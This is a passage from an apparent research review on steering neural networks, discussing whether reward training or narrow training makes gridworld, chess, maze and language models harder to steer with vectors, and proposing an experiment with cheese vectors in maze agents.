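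There is a theoretical problem too. The method assumes that the best policy gets the best outcome every time, which is true on a grid where moves have certain results. Post-training usually penalises a model for moving away from the original model π₀, and Bhalla and colleagues give the best policy under that penalty as

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

where *r* is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty. This policy spreads its probability over many answers, including some with lower rewards, so the assumption seems to fail. For now the suggestion is a research proposal, and even on the grid the method only partly predicted what steering would do.

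### Reward or narrow training

Most of this evidence suggests that training on reward is not the obstacle. In language models, vectors trained only on reward came close to full fine-tuning, and a tool-calling feature that steered very well was specific to the copy trained with reward. Among narrow networks, Policy Gradient Steering affected both the gridworld policy, which learned from reward, and the chess networks, which learned by imitating human moves.

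There is a stronger case that narrow training is an obstacle than that the training signal is. Reinforcement learning on maths mostly drew out abilities that the language model already had, whereas a small agent trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to draw out. How strongly the grid agents resisted steering also depended on what they had practised. The maze transformers were trained to predict tokens, as language models are, but this did not make them easy to edit. That result would be expected if the variety of the data matters more than the signal.

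Every reward-trained language model here first learned to predict text, so its convenient directions for steering may have formed then. The main uncertainty is whether training by reward from the start would produce less convenient ones. To test this, researchers could train one network on the cheese mazes by reward and an identical network to predict the first one's moves, then compute a cheese vector for each. If the vectors worked equally well, the training signal would matter little, at least for a goal as simple as cheese.
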